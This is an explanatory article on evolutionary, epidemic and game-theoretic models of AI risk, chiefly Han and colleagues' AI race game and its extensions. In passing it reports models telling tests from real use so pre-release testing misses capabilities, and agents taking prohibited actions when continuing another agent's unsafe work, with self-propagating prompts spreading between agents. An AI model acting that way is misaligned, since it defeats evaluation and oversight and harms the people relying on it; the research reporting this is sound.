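# Using biology-inspired and mathematical models to forecast the hazards of emerging AI technologies

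## What these models borrow from biology, and what counts as a forecast

Biology-inspired models of AI risk use equations to describe how AI developers, AI systems or pieces of text compete, multiply and spread. The equations come from evolutionary theory, epidemiology (the study of how diseases spread) and ecology (the study of how populations live off a shared environment). Researchers use these models to work out which developments in AI could become dangerous, and under what conditions, while there is still little experience to go on.

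In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In a technology's early stages, when control is possible, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, traces the early ignorance to the way technologies grow. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only after firms have put it into products, sold it at scale and tied it into the economy, by which time it is also hard to change.

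In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar bind for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. They also report a cause of delay peculiar to AI. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release can miss dangerous capabilities.

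In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) cite the Collingridge dilemma as their reason for building a model. They had too little data on the competition between AI developers, so they wrote down rules for such a competition and calculated what would follow. The dilemma is a good reason to want forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone can make them. As Genus and Stirling read him, Collingridge himself cared less about predicting outcomes than about choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake, with small units, low fixed costs and several options still open.

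### The case for models with feedback

Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, made the general argument for treating AI hazards as processes that unfold over time. They criticized the usual form of risk assessment, in which experts list harms, score each by likelihood and damage, and sort the scores into classes. The EU's AI Act takes broadly this approach. Such lists often start from harms already identified, and they are poorly suited to harms that arise when several factors interact for years.

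Their main case is the British school examinations of 2020. The government had cancelled the exams because of COVID-19, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, assigned grades with an algorithm that combined past results with each school's ranking of its pupils. About 40% of students received a lower grade than they could reasonably have expected, and the worst predictions clustered in disadvantaged areas, even though Ofqual had checked the algorithm for bias. Nobody ran a simulation of the algorithm's effects on different groups, but Kondor and colleagues conjecture that one open to students, parents and teachers might have exposed the problem in time.

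They did run their own simulation, on an artificial social network of 2,000 people. A minority made up 30% of the network, and people in both groups tended to link to others in their own group. PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to order web pages, ranked everyone by their position in the network. At each step the program replaced five randomly chosen links with new ones, which were more likely to lead to highly ranked people, then ranked everyone again. This created a feedback loop between the ranking and the links. Over 60 steps, the minority's share of the top tenth of the ranking fell from 23.4% to 21.8%.

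A fall of 1.6 percentage points is modest beside the 6.6 points by which the minority already fell short of its 30% share at the start. Another measure changed more. The smallest top group in which the minority had its full 30% grew from the top 56% of the ranking to the top 71%. Because the network was artificial, the direction of the change is more useful than its size, which is a poor guide to any real website. Kondor and colleagues recommend such models especially where it is "too risky to wait for the data to unfold". Their argument doesn't require the models to be biological, but biology offers feedback models that scientists have studied for decades and compared with real populations.

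### Evolution, epidemics and ecology

A farmer who breeds each year from the woolliest sheep ends up with a woollier flock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains Darwin's theory by comparing the struggle for existence to such a breeder. In *The units of selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced the theory to three principles: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). Fitness here means a type's success at leaving copies, relative to its rivals, and selection is the change in a population caused by some types leaving more copies than others.

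Small differences in fitness compound over generations. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a type that leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals. The ratio of this type to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the type makes up half the population when 1.1ⁿ reaches 99, at about n = 48 generations.

Lewontin's principles do not mention genes, and he applied them to every level of biological organisation, so modellers can try them on anything that leaves copies. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread in a population when individuals copy the successful ones more often. It treats a strategy as the organism. The mathematician The Anh Han applies this to companies that build AI. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, explains that the payoff from the game counts as fitness. Strategies are inherited through imitation, so a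 company that sees a rival prosper by skipping safety tests may start skipping them too. Other researchers treat the AI model itself, which people or programs can copy with changes, as the organism, and ask what would happen if such copying escaped human control.

Epidemic models deal with transmission and recovery. An office cold will do as an example. Its spread depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of others that one infected person goes on to infect. *The Basic Reproduction Number*, a set of course notes from Stanford, breaks the number into three factors:

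R₀ = τ × c × d

Here τ is the chance of infection per contact, c is the number of contacts per day and d is the number of days a person stays infectious. The zero means that everybody is still susceptible. If the cold passes on in 5% of contacts, and a sick worker has ten contacts a day for four days, R₀ is 2 and the number of cases at first doubles with each round of infection. If people halve their contacts, each case leads to one new case on average. With even fewer contacts, the outbreak shrinks.

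Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R₀ depends on human behaviour and surroundings as well as on the pathogen, so it is not a constant of the pathogen. The same caution applies to AI.

In the AI version, the infected individual is usually an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent, defines the individual more narrowly, as a single working session of an agent. An unsafe plan, which corresponds to the virus, spreads between sessions through messages, shared files or the output of tools. The receiving agent becomes infected only if it accepts the plan and acts on it, and it recovers if it then corrects itself. A prompt, meaning a piece of text that instructs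 a model, can also act as the virus when it induces each agent that reads it to pass it on.

Ecology adds limits to growth. Fish in a garden pond multiply quickly when there are few of them and slowly once food runs short. In the simplest model, the growth rate per fish shrinks by the factor 1 − N/K, where N is the number of fish and K is the number the pond can support. If the pond can support 100 fish, the growth rate per fish is 90% of its maximum when there are 10 fish and 10% when there are 90. A second species that eats the same food leaves room for fewer of the first. When ecologists' equations describe AI, the organism can be an agent or a type of AI system in use, and the limited resource can be computing power, customers or people's attention. The three borrowed ideas overlap here, because shortage is much of the reason that differences between types lead to differences in survival.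 Lewontin sets Darwin's argument in "a finite and risky environment".

### Four kinds of forecast

A conditional forecast predicts what will follow if stated conditions hold, without claiming that they do. Han and colleagues make one using their race game, in which developers choose in each round between safe work and faster, unsafe work. They predict that developers who ignore safety will win if supremacy in some field of AI can be reached soon and the risk of disaster is not too high. A win for careful developers in such a race would count against the forecast, but a long race would not test it. Modellers can therefore usually excuse a failed forecast by finding some condition that was missing, unless they stated the conditions beforehand in terms that outsiders can measure.

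A threshold is a value at which the outcome changes in kind, as an epidemic does at R = 1. Steady spread below a proposed threshold would be evidence against it, and so would a change too gradual to place at any one value. Some diseases persist with a calculated R₀ below 1, so 1 was not the true threshold for them. An outbreak that dies out above the threshold is weaker evidence, because chance matters when there are few cases. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 2, about one in five outbreaks that begin with a single person still die out. Researchers therefore need repeated trials on both sides of a threshold to test it.

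Some models only rank situations by how dangerous they are. The sorting by likelihood and damage that Kondor and colleagues criticise is one such ranking, and simulations can produce them too. A ranking can be useful because its order may be right even when every number behind it is wrong. Evidence against it would be a run of cases in which situations ranked near the bottom did as much harm as those near the top. For severe AI accidents, that evidence may take a long time to accumulate.

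A dated prediction names an event and a time, for instance that criminals will carry out a certain kind of AI-enabled attack every week by the end of 2028. If the forecaster has defined the event exactly, anyone can check by that date whether it has happened. If the forecaster attached a probability, one miss is only weak evidence against the forecast, since events given a 70% chance should fail to occur three times in ten. Evolutionary models rarely produce dates, because they run in generations or rounds and someone has to decide how long a round lasts. Han says that his model of the AI race includes no assumption about how long the race will take.

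Any of these forecasts can also alter what it predicts. Kondor and colleagues point out that an intervention based on a risk assessment becomes part of the system being assessed. If regulators guard against the situation ranked highest, their precautions may keep it harmless, and the ranking will look mistaken. A forecast can also help make itself come true. Genus and Stirling recount an example from energy planning that Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners expected demand to grow, so they built more supply. Consumers adjusted to the supply and demand grew, so the forecast's success did not show that the planners had understood demand.

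### Correct mathematics, wrong subject

A proof shows only that its result follows from its assumptions. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter in the philosophy of biology, contrasts Darwin's summary of his theory, which generalises about actual species, with Lewontin's, which is best read as a conditional statement that evolution by natural selection will follow wherever his three principles hold. Whether they hold for AI systems is a question of fact that mathematics alone can't settle.

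The calculation for the type that needed 48 generations to grow from 1% of a population to half assumed inheritance. If developers instead built every new AI system from scratch, a successor would resemble its predecessor no more than it resembled any other system. If one new system in a hundred had the trait, the trait's share would then stay near 1%, however large its advantage in copying. The mathematics of selection would still be correct, but it would not apply. Models of imitation similarly assume that developers copy whoever earns more, so they do not fit a developer whose conduct depends mainly on the law or its founders' convictions.

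A model's assumptions may also hold while the values of its inputs remain unknown. Han concedes that using his race model for regulation requires estimates of how risky it is to skip safety and how much a developer gains by skipping it, and that the data for those estimates are usually missing early in a technology's life. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, because researchers turned to models when data were scarce, and the models need those same data as inputs.

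Epidemiologists rarely measure R₀ directly, and the values they calculate depend on the structure of the model, according to Delamater and colleagues. R is even harder to estimate for AI agents. Wu and colleagues tested four AI systems, which carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of cases when given another agent's half-finished unsafe work to continue. If 40–95% were the chance of infection per contact, R would pass 1 once each affected agent exposed between 1.1 and 2.5 others before it recovered. Wu and colleagues did not measure the number of exposures in any working system, and they note that messages agents send each other on their own may differ from those in the test. They therefore do not claim to have shown a self-sustaining outbreak.

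When modellers don't know a parameter's exact value, they can run the calculation over a range of values. Han and colleagues report that their main results hold under other parameter settings, in races with more than two competitors, and when a disaster also hurts the other developers. A result that holds across the plausible range does not depend on knowing the exact value, but it still depends on developers imitating one another in roughly the way the equations require, which varying the parameters cannot test.

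## The race game: when developers gain by skipping safety

Suppose two companies are building an AI system for the same market. One checks each version for safety before starting on the next, while the other skips the checks and moves faster. Han and colleagues built the race game to find out which company other developers would copy, and whether that would leave developers as a group better off.

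### The rules of the race

A safe developer needs W rounds to reach the final prize B, which stands for supremacy in some field of AI, and pays a cost c in every round for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and developers who finish together split it. In every round, the developers also divide a smaller benefit b, the income from intermediate products, in proportion to their speed.

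A developer that always skips safety has probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. The risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer skips safety, so skipping it half the time halves the risk. In each round, an unsafe developer also has probability p_fo of being found out, in which case it earns nothing for that round but can still win the final prize.

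| Symbol | Meaning | Value in most of the published examples |
|---|---|---|
| W | rounds a safe developer needs | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | final prize | 10,000 |
| b | benefit shared in each round | 4 |
| c | cost of safety per round | 1 |
| s | speed advantage of unsafe work | 1.5 |
| p_r | disaster probability | varied from 0 to 1 |
| p_fo | detection probability per round | varied from 0 to 1 |

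With these values and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, which is b/2 minus the cost of safety. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. If unsafe work has a 50% chance of being detected, the safe developer often has the market to itself, so the unsafe one earns 1.2 and the safe one 1.8. These figures do not yet include the risk of disaster.

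Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditional. A conditional developer starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Han and colleagues included this strategy because earlier research had found that such reciprocity supports cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly.

### How a strategy spreads

Han and colleagues usually simulated a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs. From time to time one developer, A, compares its average payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another developer, B, and may switch to B's strategy. The Fermi function, a formula borrowed from physics, gives the chance that it switches:

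probability that A copies B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0, developers copy at random. At β = 0.1, the usual value in the published examples, A copies a rival that earns 10 more with probability 73% and one that earns 30 more with probability 95%. It also copies a rival that earns 10 less with probability 27%, so the model allows for mistakes.

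Very occasionally a developer also tries a strategy that nobody else is using. Han and colleagues assume that this is so rare that each newcomer either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. The chance that it takes over is its fixation probability, ρ:

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ Π e^(−β[P_new(j) − P_old(j)]))

Here P_new(j) and P_old(j) are the average payoffs of the two strategies when j developers use the new one. The product runs from j = 1 to i, and the sum runs from i = 1 to Z − 1, where Z is the population size. Each factor in the product is the ratio of the chance of losing an adopter to the chance of gaining one. If the two strategies always earn the same, every factor is 1 and ρ is 1/Z, or 1% in a population of 100.

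The population therefore moves between three uniform states: all safe, all unsafe and all conditional. The stationary distribution is the long-run share of time it spends in each. Suppose there were only two strategies, safe and unsafe. If a lone unsafe developer's strategy had a 2% chance of spreading through an entire safe population, and a lone safe developer's had a 1% chance of spreading through an entire unsafe one, the population would be unsafe two-thirds of the time.

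There is a shortcut for telling which of two takeovers is likelier. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if it earns more when half the population uses each. Writing Π(A,B) for what A earns against B, the condition in a large population is:

Π(A,A) + Π(A,B) > Π(B,A) + Π(B,B)

### The short race

A race is short in this model when the final prize, spread over the rounds, is much larger than the benefit of a single round. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is 100 per round and the benefit is 4, so a first calculation can leave out the round benefits, detection and the cost of safety. The last column below uses s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6.

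| Developer | Rival | Average payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | B/(2W) | 50 |
| unsafe | safe | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | 60 |
| unsafe | unsafe | (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) | 30 |
| safe | unsafe | 0 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing an option that leaves both worse off if both choose it. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns 60 instead of 50. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 30 instead of 0. Each developer therefore gains by skipping safety whatever the other does, but if both skip it, each earns 30 instead of the 50 they would earn if both were safe. Restoring the small terms, with p_fo = 0.5, changes the payoffs of 60, 50, 30 and 0 only slightly, to about 60.5, 51, 30.6 and 1.8.

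Safety is better for the group when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones:

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s

Whether imitation leads there depends on risk dominance, which adds up each strategy's two payoffs:

B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the thresholds for p_r are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe work benefits the group more than safe work and spreads through imitation. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where safe work benefits the group more and spreads. The dilemma zone lies between the two, and in a short race they see a need for regulation only there. In their simulations, which agree with the formulas, unsafe developers dominated at p_r = 0.6 and the two safer strategies dominated at p_r = 0.9.

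In the worked example with β = 0.1, a single unsafe developer has about a 65% chance of taking over a population of 99 safe ones. The chance of the reverse takeover is less than one in 10⁸⁰. Conditional developers make little difference, because by the time they respond, the unsafe rival is a round ahead, and in a short race that lead determines who gets the prize. Detection doesn't help either, because an unsafe developer who is caught loses only some sales, which are trivial beside the prize.

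The dilemma zone contains two different games, divided at p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Below that value, a developer gains by skipping safety even if it is certain that its rivals are safe. Above it, a credible assurance that its rivals are safe would be enough to make safety the better choice. At p_r = 0.7, for example, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 45, less than the 50 it would have earned by staying safe, so nobody in an already safe population gains by switching. Unsafe work still wins in the long run because it earns more once half the population has adopted it. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, draws a related distinction between people who are racing and people whose incentives form a race. Only incentives that form a race could justify a developer's claim that it has to take risks to keep up.

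These thresholds also depend on the model's choice to measure payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win no more than two safe ones, since both pairs split the same B, but the unsafe pair gets it sooner. Counting per round makes sense if developers go straight into another race of the same kind. If there is only one race, and finishing sooner has no value in itself, s drops out of both formulas. Safety is then better for the group at any risk above zero, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67.

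The model also assumes that developers compare average payoffs when they decide whom to imitate. Unsafe developers average 60 because the 40% who escape disaster earn 150 and the rest earn nothing. Real companies may notice the survivors more than the failures. If so, unsafe work would look better to them than it does in the model, and it would spread at even higher levels of risk.

### The long race and the case for taking risks

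In the long race, the same prize is spread over a million rounds and adds only 0.01 to each, so developers gain mainly from the benefits they earn every round. Whether a race counts as short also depends on the size of the prize. With a prize a thousand times larger, a race of 100,000 rounds would still count as short. Han's example of a result that would probably take very long to reach is AI that can do anything humans do. The prize for it would also be enormous, so that race might still count as short.

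Without detection, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 2 × (1 − p_r), so safety is better for the group only if p_r exceeds 0.5. Speed does not affect this comparison, and unsafe developers as a group gain only what they save on safety. The threshold is high because safety takes half of a safe developer's income in the published examples. In general, the threshold without detection is 2c/b, so it would fall to 0.1 if precautions took a tenth of income.

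Conditional developers do much better here because they lose only one of a million rounds before they respond. According to the published formula, they are risk-dominant over unsafe developers once p_r exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation therefore leads to safety, although the group would earn more by skipping it. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this range should promote unsafe behaviour, which they also call speedy innovation, for instance by monitoring developers less. At p_r = 0.4, this would raise the average payoff from 1 to 1.2 per round, but with a 40% chance that a developer loses everything.

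This conclusion partly depends on a questionable payoff. A conditional developer that meets an unsafe one is unsafe in every round but the first, so under the model's rules it should run almost the full risk of disaster. The published payoff for this case omits that risk. With the risk included, conditional developers become risk-dominant only when p_r exceeds 0.5. Safety becomes better for the group at the same threshold, so there is no longer a range in which risk-taking needs encouragement.

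When detection is common (p_fo = 0.5), always-safe developers are risk-dominant over unsafe ones at any level of risk, even though two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones up to p_r = 0.33. Up to that level of risk, monitoring holds back behaviour that would pay better on average. In his 2023 summary, Han did not repeat the advice to promote risk-taking. He wrote that under screening, winning companies act unsafely only when the risk is low, and that such risk-taking "should be regulated for society's benefit".

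### Who bears the losses

All these comparisons of what is better for the group count only developers, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff in a population of developers. They mention that a disaster might affect society as a whole and refer readers to their supplement, but the supplement extends the losses only to the other developers in the same race.

In that version, a safe developer loses a fraction γ of its payoff when its unsafe rival causes a disaster. The short-race thresholds stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has no prize to lose. In the long race, the change lowers the payoff from safety, so more developers abandon it. Han and colleagues count this as a welfare improvement because it shrinks the zone in which developers are too cautious.

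However, they left one payoff unchanged. When both developers are unsafe, each still loses its gains only with probability p_r, as if the other's disaster could not affect it. If the disasters are independent and either one ruins both developers, each keeps its gains with probability (1 − p_r)². If a setback instead harms only the developer that suffers it, it is just as reasonable to assume that the survivor takes the whole prize. In the main version, a safe developer gets nothing even when its unsafe rival is ruined.

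The table below compares these assumptions for a short race with s = 1.5, counting only the final prize. Only the first row comes from Han and colleagues; the others repeat their calculation with different payoffs.

| Effect of a disaster | Safety is better for the group above | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|
| Published version | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Ruins one developer, and the survivor takes the whole prize | 0.58 | 0.59 |
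| Ruins both developers, whoever caused it | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Published version, with outsiders losing ten times what the developer loses | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The dilemma zone nearly vanishes if a surviving developer can collect the prize after a disaster, and it grows if disasters are shared. The size of the zone therefore depends about as much on what happens to the prize after a disaster as on how likely the disaster is.

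The last row includes losses to people outside the race. If they lose h times as much as the ruined developer, the first threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). The second threshold stays the same, because developers who copy whoever earns most have no reason to respond to other people's losses. Almost the whole innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone. In the long race without detection, the published case for encouraging risk no longer holds once outsiders lose as much as the developer does.

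The model also omits outsiders' gains from AI, such as better cancer diagnosis. If outsiders gained ten times the developer's own prize from a success and lost ten times as much in a disaster, the threshold in the last row would be 0.17 instead of 0.03, still only about half the published value. The advice to promote risk-taking is reasonable when a failure, such as a bad product launch, costs investors their money, but not when an accident harms people who never entered the race.

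### More competitors

With N developers in each race instead of two, the group's threshold in a short race stays at 1 − 1/s. The threshold at which imitation selects safety becomes:

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

For two developers, N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78 for two developers, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. A larger race is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to beat all the safe ones to the prize, so safety spreads only if unsafe work almost always ends in ruin.

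In a long race, more competitors make unsafe work look better for the group as well. Han and colleagues used b = 6 for these examples. At that value and without detection, safety is better for the group when p_r is above 0.33 with two developers, but only when it is above 0.83 with five. This happens because the developers divide a market of fixed size while each pays the full cost of safety. With six developers, that cost would use up all the income. The effect would be weaker if the market grew with the number of firms or if firms could share safety costs.

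### An earlier model without evolution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published six years before the race game, models a race to build the first powerful AI but does not include imitation. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which equals its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each team also has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds its AI first. When μ is large, skill matters more than skipping safety.

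A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth its safety level times e. On the other side, it already had a chance of 1/n of winning, and it has now made that win more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance at:

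safety = μ/(en), or full safety if this is 1 or more

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and e is halved to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

Disaster was more likely when teams had information about skill. At μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill take full precautions. If each knows its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if each also knows the other's, it is 42%. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader who sees a rival close behind can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. When enmity is low and skill matters little, disaster can be more likely if teams know only their own skill than if they know both.

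In both models, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. The teams in the earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice*, calculate their best response to one another, while the developers in the race game copy what has worked, so the result depends less on either account of how developers behave. In the earlier model, however, extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take safety risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

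Armstrong and colleagues also reported the chance of disaster, so readers can attach their own estimate of the harm to the rest of the world, whereas Han and colleagues' zones have the developers' valuation built in. But Armstrong and colleagues' model lacks round-by-round income and detection, so it can't be used to analyze the long race.

### What the simulation did not do

In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) describe their simulation of competing developers. The program assigned each virtual developer a behaviour and calculated which behaviours prospered. It used no information about any real project, so a regulator would have to supply it. Lifewire, a technology news site, reported that AI can determine which types of research project might need more regulation, but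 no AI system did this.

The article in The Conversation simplifies the research. Han and colleagues write there that developers who always overlook safety "always won" the short races, which they call sprints, and that regulating sprints would make sense. In the model, however, unsafe developers win a short race only if the disaster probability is below the upper threshold, and regulation improves the developers' welfare only in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues also describe tests of sanctions and rewards, which belong to later versions of the model.

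In their original work, Han and colleagues listed several things the race game leaves out. Unsafe work might lengthen the race, for example if repeated scandals slow everyone down, but the model keeps the race length, W, fixed. Public trust in AI and talk about how close the finish is could also affect how long a race takes. They also treat general AI as the prize of a single race, although they expect it to require solving several subproblems, each with a race of its own length.

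## The race game with networks, regulators and real players

In the original race game, every developer is equally likely to race against, and to copy, every other. Real companies are less alike, since a large one may compete in a dozen markets and a start-up in only one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the developers on networks to test whether such inequality changes how often they skip safety precautions. Related models add sanctions, pledges, regulators and users. Since 2025, researchers have also had language models and people play some of these games.

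### Unequal connections

As a baseline, Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 100 developers, in which everyone races everyone else. They compared it with a square lattice of 1,024 developers, each racing its four nearest neighbours, and with two kinds of scale-free network. In a scale-free network, most developers have only a few links, while a handful of hubs have dozens. These networks had 1,000 developers with an average of four links each. In one kind, newcomers linked mainly to developers that already had many links. In the other, each newcomer linked to the developers at both ends of an existing link, which produced many triangles of mutual competitors.

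Every developer followed one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. It raced all its neighbours, added up its payoffs, and occasionally compared the total with that of a random neighbour, whose strategy it might then copy. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free kind and ran the simulation 25 times on each for every combination of conditions.

The lattice made almost no difference. On the scale-free networks, unsafe work became rarer in almost all parameter regions, especially when the networks had many triangles. The dilemma zone of the short race shrank but did not disappear, and the networks didn't help near its lower end. In long races, they made unsafe work more common where the risk was low enough to make it worthwhile, and occasionally where the risk was too high.

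Hubs cause this effect. In the earlier short-race example, with s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, a safe developer earns 50 per round against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe rival and 30 against an unsafe one. A developer with four neighbours can therefore earn at most 240. A hub with 40 neighbours can easily earn more than that with either strategy, so its neighbours tend to copy it. Once they have, a safe hub earns 40 × 50 = 2,000, but an unsafe one earns only 40 × 30 = 1,200, because the safe rivals it was profiting from have become unsafe too. The safe hub therefore has the advantage when the two compete for imitators.

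The same arithmetic explains why networks fail at lower risks. At p_r = 0.6, an unsafe hub earns more than a safe one only while at least 27 of its 40 neighbours are still safe. At p_r = 0.4, an unsafe developer earns 90 against a safe rival and 45 against an unsafe one, so five safe neighbours are enough for an unsafe hub to earn more than a safe one.

All this depends on developers comparing total payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each total by the number of neighbours, the effect almost vanished, because a hub no longer looked more successful than anyone else. Totals are reasonable if a company can enter forty markets and do as well in each as a company that enters only one, but averages are better if the larger company has to split its engineers and computers among its markets.

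Cimpeanu and colleagues also converted the best-connected developers, or hubs, one by one into "safety zealots", who stay safe whatever they earn. In short races, this made the rest of the network much safer when p_r was 0.5, but reduced risk-taking only gradually when p_r was 0.1 and risk-taking was advantageous. In long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone else choose safety, even when developers would have earned more by taking risks. Zealots had little effect in a well-mixed population.

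This suggests that a regulator could focus on a few influential companies. However, a zealot in the simulation never goes bankrupt, even if it loses every race. The network of leading AI developers may also be nothing like a scale-free one. These developers are few and mostly compete for the same customers, so the well-mixed baseline describes them at least as well.

### Sanctions and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two strategies to the short race that let developers who are always safe change a rival's speed. A sanctioning developer slows its rival by s_β if the rival was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarding developer speeds up a safe rival by s_β, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Either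 action also slows the developer that takes it by s_α.

Suppose that a sanction slows both developers by the same amount x. In a race of many rounds, the condition for sanctioning developers to be risk-dominant over unsafe ones is approximately:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x), for x up to s

For rewards, the condition is:

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

The table applies these conditions to a speed advantage of 1.5.

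| Incentive | Effect on speed | Safer strategy is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | p_r = 0.78 |
| sanction | slows both by 1.125 | p_r = 0.56 |
| sanction | slows both by 1.5, which stops the unsafe developer | p_r = 0.33 |
| reward | gives the rival 3 and costs the giver 1.5 | p_r = 0.44 |

A sanction that stops the race altogether therefore covers the whole dilemma zone. A weaker sanction also helps, even though the unsafe developer still wins, because the win takes more rounds and the model counts payoffs per round. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, the threshold would be 0.67 with or without the weaker sanction.

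A sanction can also change who wins the race. If it slows the safe developer by 0.3 and the unsafe one by 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5, so the safe developer wins the prize. Safe behaviour then spreads even if skipping safety carries no risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because it suppresses unsafe work where that work would give developers a higher payoff. As in the original race game, their judgement doesn't count harm to outsiders.

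Neither sanctions nor rewards keep a population safe permanently. When there are no unsafe developers, safe developers who never sanction anyone do as well as those who would, so they can become common by chance. Unsafe developers can then exploit them until sanctioning developers return. Developers who reward others stay rare because other safe developers accept their help and give none. But even a few can make a population safer, because they can displace unsafe developers before these free riders replace them.

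Han and colleagues recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unclear, because rewards did not suppress beneficial risk-taking in their simulations. They prefer sanctions when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. However, the reward in the table is large enough that two developers who reward each other both reach a speed of 2.5, faster than the unsafe developer. Sharing research could conceivably have this effect, since a company that shares a result still has it, but lending staff could not.

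### Pledges that developers can refuse

Before sanctioning all unsafe work, a regulator needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem. Before each race, each developer can pledge to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both pledge. Pledging may slightly reduce a developer's payoff. Only developers that break an agreement face a sanction, which again reduces their speed.

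| Strategy | Pledges? | If there is an agreement | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| enforcer | yes | safe, and sanctions a cheat | unsafe |
| free rider | yes | safe, but never sanctions | unsafe |
| cheat | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| open refuser | no | does not arise | unsafe |
| independent safe developer | no | does not arise | safe |

The last column explains most of the result. An enforcer drops its precautions when it meets an open refuser, so the refuser can't exploit it. In the example with p_r = 0.6, both then earn 30, while two enforcers earn 50 each. Ignoring the cost of pledging, enforcers do better than open refusers exactly when safety is better for the developers as a group, which here means when p_r is above 0.33. Below that value, open refusers spread, which is also better for the group.

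Cheats are the remaining danger, because they would earn 60 against a partner who kept the agreement and did nothing about the breach. If a sanction slows both sides by 1, the formula for sanctions implies that enforcers beat cheats only above p_r = 0.6. In the simulations, cheats appeared with this inefficient sanction but were not a problem when the sanction slowed the enforcer by 0.3 and the cheat by 1. Results were similar when an institution, rather than the enforcers, punished the cheats.

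Han later presented voluntary agreements as a way around the lack of data on risk, since nobody has to know p_r in advance. The partners do need to know whether the other side kept the agreement, and in the model they find out after one round. In the model, players who openly refuse an agreement are also free to take risks with other people's safety. When accidents harm outsiders, the case for tolerating these players is as weak as the original game's case for risk-taking.

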